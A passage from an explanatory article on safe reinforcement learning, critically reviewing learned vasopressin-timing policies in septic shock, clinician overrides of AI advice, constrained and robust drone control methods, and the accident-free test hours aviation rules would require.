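The eight patients in the last row account for almost three quarters of the estimate. If a quarter of the patients in every row died, the estimated mortality under the candidate policy would be 25 percent. With one death in the last row instead of two, it would be 16 percent.

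The *effective sample size* measures this loss of information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here, the 1,000 records give about as much information as 15 patients treated by the candidate. With five decisions instead of three, they would give about as much as one patient.

The same weights can estimate a safety cost, but checking a strict limit takes far more data. If none of 15 patients had a severe event, the true rate could still be as high as 18 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1 percent takes about 300 effective patients with no events, or about 20,000 records in this example.

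There are two common ways to reduce the dependence on a few patients. One is to fit a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ that predicts the outcome of each action, and to use its predictions directly. This is stable, but wrong if the model is wrong. The *doubly robust* method uses the weights to correct the model. For a single decision with outcome $r_i$, it is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[\sum_a \pi(a|s_i)\,\hat Q(s_i,a) + w_i\,\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

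With enough data, this gives the right answer if either the model or the doctors' estimated probabilities are correct.

None of these methods removes confounding. In the earlier example with hidden severity, importance weighting, the outcome model and the doubly robust method all estimate a mortality of 47 percent for a policy that gives everyone the drug, but the true figure is 35 percent. Zhao therefore treats agreement between estimators as a useful check, but not as a reason to ignore the assumptions they share. Zhao also thinks studies should report the effective sample size and the share of the policy's decisions that the records can't reliably support.

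### When to start vasopressin

In the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to deciding each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether a patient already on norepinephrine should start vasopressin. They trained the policy on records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

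The reward combined hospital mortality, blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, lactate (a sign of poor oxygen supply) and an organ failure score, each with a preset weight. Kalimouttou and colleagues describe no limits or uncertainty set. The reward also omitted the harms that de Nadal counted.

In the outside hospitals, the learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, while doctors started it in 31 percent. It would also have started it sooner, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The rule's reward, estimated by importance weighting, was 31 units higher than the doctors' (95 percent interval 15 to 52). In the 628 patients held back from the original hospitals, the difference was 15 units (interval −48 to 129). These units depend on the weights used in the reward, so the differences can't be converted into lives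 saved.

A separate analysis compared hours in which doctors acted as the rule advised with hours in which they didn't. After adjustment for recorded differences, acting as advised was associated with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). However, few patients were treated exactly as the rule advised. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin at some point and for whom the rule advised it, only 14 percent started it in the advised hour.

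Several further results weaken the case for the rule. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues gave the parts of the reward equal weights, or when they used two-hour steps. It also weakened when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, to an odds ratio of 0.91 with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. This is a large change, because with hourly steps an outcome at hour 120 counts for 30 percent of its full value at 0.99 and only 0.2 percent at 0.95. The sensitivity to weights and step length is harder to excuse, because no clinical fact determines either.

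The choice of simpler rules for comparison also favored the learned rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues tested three, and all were associated with higher mortality than the doctors' own decisions. But one required a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, almost twice the dose at which doctors typically started, and another required a delay of at least 12 hours. An early simple rule would have been a better test of whether the learned rule's complexity adds anything.

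To judge how much hidden confounding could matter, the study reports an *E-value* of 1.46. This is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked both to following the rule and to survival, as a ratio of risks, to explain the whole association. The figure comes from turning the odds ratio into an approximate risk ratio, $R = \sqrt{1/0.81} = 1.11$, and calculating

$$R + \sqrt{R\,(R-1)} = 1.46$$

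The same formula gives 1.27 for 0.91, the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect. A factor of that strength is plausible. The records lacked the source of each infection and how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could affect both treatment and survival. However, two checks designed to expose spurious associations found none.

De Nadal's study shows how easily such an association can arise. The hospital's protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25, and not before. Of the patients whose treatment followed the protocol, 31 percent died, compared with 53 percent of the rest. De Nadal does not claim that following it saved lives, and the patients whose treatment departed from it may have been the difficult cases. The study also gives a weak reason for caution about early treatment. Its percentages imply that atrial fibrillation developed in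 9 of 19 patients who started vasopressin too early, and in 5 of 38 whose doctors withheld it past the threshold.

Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, said in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### A randomised trial of earlier treatment

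Before 2026, OVISS agreed with other hints that starting vasopressin earlier was better. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, guidelines recommend adding vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of roughly 0.25 to 0.50. The review also describes the VANISH trial, in which patients started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 and fewer needed artificial kidney support.

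A much larger trial, VASSPR, then compared early and late treatment. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* defines early treatment as starting vasopressin when the other drugs reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and late treatment as waiting until they reach 0.4. Each hospital followed one strategy and later switched to the other. The trial enrolled 3,959 adults at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho between February 2024 and July 2025, as Europa Press reported in *Sepsis* (2026). Over 28 days, the investigators found no significant difference in survival, time out of hospital or other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early treatment. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no benefit from starting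 earlier.

VASSPR did not test the OVISS rule, which weighs lactate, organ failure and time as well as the norepinephrine dose. But the trial's two dose thresholds are further apart than the norepinephrine doses at which vasopressin typically starts under the rule (0.20) and under ordinary care (0.37). If the apparent benefit in OVISS came mainly from starting vasopressin sooner, some of it should have appeared in VASSPR.

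A rough calculation suggests that the trial was large enough to detect an odds ratio of 0.81. If a third of patients die under ordinary care, that ratio would lower mortality by 4.5 percentage points, and a trial of this size that randomised individual patients would measure the difference to within about 3 points either way. However, assigning whole hospitals makes the estimate less precise, and any doctors who departed from their assigned strategy would have made the groups more alike. Only a trial of the rule itself could settle whether choosing the right moment for each patient helps.

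### When clinicians override the advice

Doctors in VASSPR could start vasopressin at a different dose than their hospital's strategy called for, or not use it. The trial therefore measured the effect of recommending a strategy, which is what a hospital controls. The same would be true of a trial of a learned policy. Zhao argues that clinicians who accept, change, delay or ignore advice create a joint human–AI policy, and that studies evaluate this joint policy.

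Suppose the system recommends action $a'$, the clinician overrides it with probability $o(s,a')$, and then chooses from $\pi_c$. The joint policy is

$$\pi_J(a|s) = \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s)\Big[\big(1-o(s,a')\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{a=a'\} + o(s,a')\,\pi_c(a|s,a')\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{a=a'\}$ is 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 otherwise.

The learned policy may break a limit that the joint policy of model and doctors meets, or the reverse. Suppose 40 of 1,000 recommended doses are unsafe, and doctors reject 200 recommendations and choose their own doses, which are unsafe 2 percent of the time.

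| How doctors respond | Unsafe recommendations accepted | Unsafe doses of their own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject 200, including 30 of the unsafe ones | 10 | 4 | 1.4% |
| Reject 200 without regard to safety | 32 | 4 | 3.6% |
| Accept everything | 40 | 0 | 4.0% |

With a limit of 2 percent, the same system passes in the first row and fails in the others. Doctors can also gradually move from one row to another. Zhao cites evidence that people come to rely too much on automated advice and that frequent alerts wear them out. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez think real applications must let humans intervene, but they don't think this makes a system safe by itself.

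A designer can handle this in the robust framework by treating the recommendation as the action and the doctor's response as part of the transition kernel. The uncertainty set can then include attentive and inattentive doctors, and in this example the worst case is 4 percent. Kwon and colleagues' simulator already does part of this, because it models whether the patient accepts each recommended dose or meal. The set would still need realistic acceptance rates, which a hospital can learn by first running the system silently and then showing its advice to a small group of doctors.

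Overrides also affect the next round of learning. Once a hospital uses the system, its records come from the joint policy $\pi_J$ rather than from doctors working alone, and computing importance weights requires the probabilities of that policy. If the hospital stores only the final dose, nobody can tell whether the doctor agreed with the system, deferred to it or never saw the advice. Zhao therefore asks researchers to record how the system presented its advice, how quickly clinicians responded and how they could override it.

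## What has been shown on drones?

Small drones have flown indoors under learned policies with explicit safety limits. In other laboratory tests, a safety filter kept a drone away from an obstacle after the wind or the payload changed. None of these flights used a policy trained for the worst case in an uncertainty set. There have also been far too few flights to show that these drones meet the accident rates in aviation rules.

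### Limits and disturbances

An operator who pays for energy across a fleet can treat battery use as an expected cost, as in the earlier example. Most other drone limits apply to a single flight or a single moment:

| Limit | Suitable form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Chance constraint on landing with charge left | One flight can't use the charge that another saved |
| Collision | Chance constraint | One collision can end the flight or injure someone |
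| No-fly area | Chance constraint for each flight | Even a brief entry breaks the rule |
| Tilt | Step-wise limit | Past a certain angle the drone may be unable to recover |
| Motor power | Step-wise limit on commands | The motors can't exceed their maximum |
| Motor wear | Expected cost | Wear builds up over many flights |

Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study drones that serve as flying radio stations. At every time step, each drone must keep its distance from the others, stay in contact with them and hold some charge in reserve.

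Wind, a changed payload and worn motors all alter the transition kernel, and they can occur together. Suppose a drone's motors can lift 1.8 times its weight. If wear cuts thrust by 10 percent and a payload adds 30 percent to the weight, the thrust-to-weight ratio falls to about 1.25. The spare thrust for resisting a gust drops from 80 percent of the drone's original weight to about 25 percent of its loaded weight.

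When commands are delayed, the drone carries out a command chosen for where it was a moment ago, so the state should include commands that have been sent but not yet carried out. Sensor errors can be large. Hsu, Meng and colleagues note in *REFORMA* that satellite positioning can be wrong by up to 2 metres and updates about once a second. A drone flying at 5 metres per second could therefore be 7 metres from its last reported position. With no other sensor, it would need a margin of at least 7 metres around a no-fly area.

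### An update that respects the limit

Mestres and colleagues, at Caltech, published the drone test that comes closest to the constrained MDP of the earlier sections in November 2026. Their method is RSGF-RL, short for robust safe gradient flow reinforcement learning. Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and let $e(\theta) = J_c(\pi_\theta) - b$ be the excess over the limit, which is zero or negative for a feasible policy. At each update, the method solves

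$$\min_v\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|v - \nabla J_r\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha\, e(\theta) + \nabla e(\theta)^\top v + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\|v\|^2 \le 0$$

and then moves the parameters by $h\,v$, where $h$ is the step size and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive settings. If the reward gradient meets the condition, the policy simply follows it. Otherwise, the policy takes the closest direction that does.

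The middle term of the condition predicts how fast the cost will rise along $v$. If the policy's cost is below the limit, it may rise slowly. If it is at the limit, it must not rise, and if it is over the limit, it must fall. The last term discourages long steps, for which this prediction is less reliable. If no direction meets the condition, the method takes a step aimed only at reducing the cost.

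In the earlier example, the drone may fly fast at most 30 percent of the time, and each unit of fast flight raises the reward by 0.8 and the cost by 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the direction is 0.05 when the share of fast flight is 0.2, zero when it is 0.3, and −0.05 when it is 0.4. The share therefore settles at the limit, without the swings of the primal-dual method.

With exact gradients and small enough steps, a policy that starts feasible stays feasible throughout training. A real learner has to estimate the gradients from simulated episodes. For a constant step size, Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy up to a chosen number of updates satisfies

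$$e(\theta_t) \;\le\; (1-\alpha h)^t\, e(\theta_0) + \big[1-(1-\alpha h)^t\big]\,\bar c, \qquad \bar c = \zeta + \varepsilon + \frac{(\sqrt{d}\,\zeta' + \varepsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - Lh)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error, which shrinks with more episodes; $\zeta$ and $\zeta'$ are the biases of the estimated cost and of each entry of its gradient; $d$ is the number of parameters; and $L$ measures how quickly the cost gradient changes. If training starts with a feasible policy, no later policy exceeds the limit by more than $\bar c$. If it starts with an infeasible one, the initial excess decays, halving every 46 updates under the drone settings of $\alpha = 0.1$ and $h = 0.15$.

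This guarantee applies to each policy separately, so a cautious policy in one round can't make up for a dangerous one in the next. Mestres and colleagues also prove that the method gets to a stationary point within an error caused by the same biases and sampling.

### The Crazyflie flights

The drone, a palm-sized quadcopter called a Crazyflie, had to reach a hover target that changed every five seconds. The arena held a varying number of obstacles, some of which moved at random while others headed for the drone. Mestres and colleagues counted a step as unsafe if the drone came within 10 centimetres of an obstacle or the edge of the arena. They aimed for at most a 5 percent chance of any unsafe step in a ten-second episode of 1,000 steps.

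RSGF-RL can use a chance constraint directly, but the researchers found that learning then tended to stall, possibly because the signal was sparse. They instead limited a total cost, with a cost of 1 for each unsafe step and a tiny cost for safe positions near a hazard. Without discounting, a limit of 0.05 on that total would have guaranteed the 5 percent target. They used a discount factor of 0.99 because it worked better, which makes the limit on the discounted total about 0.005. Their formula then gives an upper bound of about 115 on the probability of an unsafe episode, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. Restoring the 5 percent guarantee would require a limit about 2,300 times stricter.

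Training used 8,192 simulated drones and about 790 million steps, or 91 days of flight. The simulator randomly varied the thrust, drag and delays, and disturbed the drones' velocity. Over five training runs, RSGF-RL earned about as much reward as PPO with hand-set safety penalties and kept the rate of unsafe episodes low throughout, while PPO was less safe as it pursued reward. Larger penalties made PPO's training unstable, although Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

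The trained policy then flew the real Crazyflie without further learning, avoiding the obstacles and staying inside the arena. The paper doesn't report the number of flights or a failure rate, so the result shows that the policy can work outside the simulator, but not how safe it is. All the learning took place in simulation, so the bound on violations during training applied only to simulated drones.

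The drone experiment did not compare RSGF-RL with any other constrained method. Mestres and colleagues made that comparison on a simulated humanoid robot that had to squat without letting its base drop below 40 centimetres. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. PPO with a well-chosen penalty weight did about as well as RSGF-RL, but the right weight depended heavily on the task.

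Despite its name, RSGF-RL has no uncertainty set of kernels. Its limit applies to the average over the randomised simulators, not to the worst one. The hardware test didn't include a deliberate change in wind or payload.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their flights didn't meet all the conditions of their theorems. They used fewer episodes per update and larger steps than the theory calls for, and biased estimates whose errors they couldn't bound tightly. Their random policies also had no cap on the size of an action, which breaks another assumption, though they say policies with a generous cap would perform equally well.

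The experiment used far fewer episodes than the theorem requires. The policy network had three hidden layers of 256 units, so it had at least 131,000 parameters. If each entry of the gradient estimate stays between −1 and 1, and the sampling error may be at most 0.001, a fifth of the limit, then the theorem requires more than six trillion episodes per update for 95 percent confidence over the roughly 4,000 updates. The experiment used 8,192 fragments of 0.24 seconds each. A bias of 0.0001 in each gradient entry would also raise $\bar c$ to about 0.007, which exceeds the limit.

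These calculations don't mean that the policy was unsafe, and Mestres and colleagues say it was much safer in practice than their guarantees imply. The evidence for its safety comes mostly from the simulated and real flights rather than from the theorem.

### Disturbances without limits

REFORMA takes the opposite approach, training a drone against disturbances without any explicit safety limit. During training, an adversary interferes with each command, so the drone carries out

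$$\bar a_t = (1-\alpha)\,a_t + \alpha\, a_t^{\text{adv}}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the adversary's strength. This resembles a small uncertainty set, since the same command can lead to many different movements. Hsu and colleagues trained ten adversaries and improved the policy against the three that did the most damage, because a single worst opponent can push learning into a poor solution. They also varied the adversary's strength and the drone's mass, size and drag. A second network learned to infer these conditions from the last 300 steps, so the policy could adapt during a flight.

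They tested the method in simulation on hovering and on flying through a gate. The scores below are rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten random seeds:

| Disturbance | Hover, PPO | Hover, REFORMA | Gate, PPO | Gate, REFORMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Noise in one part of the command | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| One part replaced at random | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
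| Adversary trained against the policy | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

REFORMA was clearly more robust than PPO and performed almost as well in calm conditions. Much of the gain came from training against a group of adversaries. An earlier method that also trains against a group, but doesn't adapt to the adversaries' strength, scored 0.40 and 0.29 in the last row. REFORMA still lost more than half its gate score when an adversary controlled between 0.5 and 1.5 percent of each command.

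Leaving the gate's boundary only reduced the reward, so a score of 0.39 doesn't show how many flights crashed. A policy could raise its average score by flying more smoothly while hitting the gate just as often. Hsu and colleagues also left out disturbances to the drone's orientation, which they plan to study later.

### Limits for a group of drones

Peng and colleagues combined a learned policy with a separate safety program for five simulated drones. The policy chose movements, radio channels and transmission power, and was trained with multipliers and growing penalties for breaking limits. If a movement would have brought two drones within 30 metres of each other or used too much charge, the safety program made the drone hover instead. The policy was still penalized for the attempt, so it learned to need fewer corrections.

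With the new method, no pair of drones came too close in 100 test episodes. A constrained baseline, MAPPO-Lagrangian, broke the distance limit 10 percent of the time, and an unconstrained method broke it 20 percent of the time. The drones carried 50 megabits of data per second with the new method and about 65 with each of the others.

The program prevented close approaches, as it was designed to. A more informative result is that a version without the program also learned to comply eventually, after crashes in training. The simulation is also easier than real flight, because drones move in one-metre steps, stop at once when they hover, and reliably receive every drone's position over a dedicated channel. A real drone can overshoot, as the survey drone at Hinkley Point did when the wind changed.

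Peng and colleagues then used the same policy for larger groups without retraining. With six to nine drones, it never attempted to break the distance limit, and with ten, the probability of an attempt was 0.001. It did not meet the radio limits, however. The original task required every broadcast to succeed, but the share that did fell from 84 percent with six drones to 52 percent with ten.

Their proof that the method meets its limits assumes that a policy with an acceptable total cost also has an acceptable expected cost at every step. They concede that this assumption looks strict. It is false in general, since many good steps can offset a very bad one in the total.

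### Filters that override unsafe actions

A run-time filter corrects a drone's commands during flight, much as the earlier shield did for insulin doses. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number $h(s)$ that is positive when the drone is safe, such as its distance from an obstacle minus a margin. In the simplest case, the filter permits a command only if

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

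so the margin can shrink only gradually. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a margin of 50 centimetres, the next margin must be at least 40. A command to move 8 centimetres towards the obstacle passes in still air. If the wind pushes the drone another 5 centimetres, the filter has to shorten the move to 5. It can do this only if its model includes the wind.

*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) gives the filter a large bank of models, each with a different combination of forces. After every step, the filter compares each model's recent predictions with the drone's actual movement. It keeps the models whose errors are within a tolerance of the smallest error, then looks for a command that is safe under all of them and as close as possible to the original. With zero tolerance, the filter uses only the best-fitting model, while a very large tolerance keeps every model in the bank, which is worst-case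 planning over a finite uncertainty set.

In simulation, a drone with an unknown 30 percent payload had to descend through five gates while the wind repeatedly reversed. The results from 26 starting positions were:

| Filter | Stayed safe | Reached the goal | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bank, three tolerances | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Best of three other adaptive filters | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| Fixed worst case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
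| Fixed model without wind or payload | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case filter was safe only because the drone climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. The test put this filter at a disadvantage, which weakens the result as evidence against worst-case planning. The filter adjusted only the total thrust, while the adaptive filters also used tilt to steer around obstacles. In the model bank, a larger tolerance increased the typical closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres and still let the drone reach the goal, so some worst-case protection was practical.

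AL-Sunni and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie beside an obstacle, using 250,000 models and the last three steps of data. With a fan blowing the drone towards the obstacle, a filter with a fixed model let it crash after about 8 seconds of hovering. The adaptive filter kept it safe for more than twice as long. In eight flights past the obstacle to a goal, the adaptive filter always kept the drone within the limit, while the fixed one broke the limit in six. The adaptive filter also coped with a weight swinging from a rope, and with the researchers cutting the rope mid-flight.

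These are real changes in dynamics, tested on hardware against an explicit limit. But the filter corrected a conventional controller, not a learned policy. All the hardware tests used zero tolerance, so they didn't cover the worst-case version. With no violations in eight flights, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

The filter's guarantee holds only if at least one of the models it keeps predicts as much danger as there really is, or more, and some command is safe under all of those models. In simulation, when the filters found no such command, they sent the original command unchanged. Every collision that occurred with the other adaptive filters in use happened after they had failed to find a safe command.

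In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) combined a safety check with a learning policy on a real Crazyflie. The drone flew through a narrowing canyon, where air from its rotors bounced off the walls and increasingly disturbed it. Before each action, a shield calculated every position the drone could reach under the expected disturbances. A conventional controller took over if any of those positions touched a wall or if the drone might be unable to return to where it was.

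One version of the shield assumed a fixed worst-case range of disturbances, and the other predicted the range from recent flight data. Over five flights with each version, the shield classified 25 percent of the policy's actions in the narrow part of the canyon as safe with the fixed range, and 63 percent with the predicted range. The learner could therefore try many more of its own actions with the predicted range.

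The percentages measure how often the shield approved an action, and Hadjiloizou and colleagues give no collision rate. The learned range covered three standard deviations on either side of the predicted average. Even if disturbances followed a normal distribution and the predictions were perfect, about 8 of the 3,000 steps in a minute would fall outside this range along each measured axis. The researchers say the method doesn't cover a sudden push. They trained the policy to copy the conventional controller, so the flights don't show whether looser checks lead to a better policy.

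Other work from 2026 builds safety into the learning itself:

- *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026) lets the policy choose only among controllers already proved to keep the drone in a safe region. This suits tilt and motor limits during hovering, but the proof depends on the model of the drone.
- *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) reports 98 safe runs out of 100 on a simulated quadrotor, while both comparison methods had none.
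- *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) held a simulated quadrotor below a ceiling and between two walls in every sampled episode.

So far, few hardware tests have combined a safety limit with changed dynamics. The tests with the fan, the swinging weight and the canyon are the clearest examples, and all three used a palm-sized drone indoors with cameras tracking its exact position. Outdoors, the drone would have to estimate its own position, so the filter would need an extra margin for errors in that estimate.

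### How many accident-free hours would be enough?

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets numerical safety targets for drone operations that carry more than minimal risk. The targets are in version 2.5 of the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which is included in EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). They match the level of safety in crewed aviation and cover only people and aircraft not involved in the operation.

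The *rule of three* gives the testing time that would support such a target. If accidents happen at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. This falls to 5 percent when $\lambda n = \ln 20$, or about 3. After $n$ hours without an accident, the rate is therefore below $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence.

| Event | Target per flight hour | Hours needed without one |
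|---|---|---|
| Death on the ground | Fewer than 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Mid-air collision, mainly uncontrolled airspace | Fewer than 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Mid-air collision, mainly controlled airspace | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

A single drone would have to fly nonstop for 342 years to reach 3 million hours. The Crazyflie's 91 simulated days of training come to about 2,200 hours, less than a thousandth of that.

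Regulators divide the risk into the chance of losing control and the chance that a loss of control kills someone, so they don't ask for 3 million test hours. SORA ranks operations by risk from level I to VI. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, requires 30, 300, 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free hours for levels I to IV if the operator relies on flight tests. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) also sets 3,000 hours for level III.

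By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a loss of control support a rate of fewer than one per 1,000 hours. For level III, a commenter in an EASA consultation document puts the expected number of deaths at about one per 1,000 losses of control. Multiplying the two rates gives one death per million hours, the target for people on the ground. The shorter test is enough only if the commenter's figure is right, which depends on the drone's size and how many people are below it.

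SORA also assumes one exit from the permitted airspace per 1,000 flight hours, according to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025). *DCRO* argues that this overstates the danger and leads to needlessly strict rules. The Crazyflie's training target was far looser, allowing a 5 percent chance of an unsafe step in each ten-second episode, or an average of 18 unsafe episodes per hour. An unsafe step meant coming within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, which isn't an accident, and the obstacles chased the drone, which they normally wouldn't. But to have only one unsafe episode per 1,000 hours, the policy would need to reduce the chance to about 1 in 360,000 per episode.

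Under the UK guidance, the designer has to confirm that the test results are still valid after any change to the tested configuration. That is hard to do for a neural network when retraining has changed all its weights, so a policy that keeps learning in service might need new tests after every update.

Test results also apply only to the mix of conditions in which the drone flew. If strong gusts make up 1 percent of a 3,000-hour test, the drone spends 30 hours in them. Thirty hours without a failure support a claim of fewer than one loss of control per 10 hours in strong gusts, which is 100 times weaker than the claim for the whole test. To show that the level III rate also holds in strong gusts, an operator would need 3,000 failure-free hours in those gusts alone.
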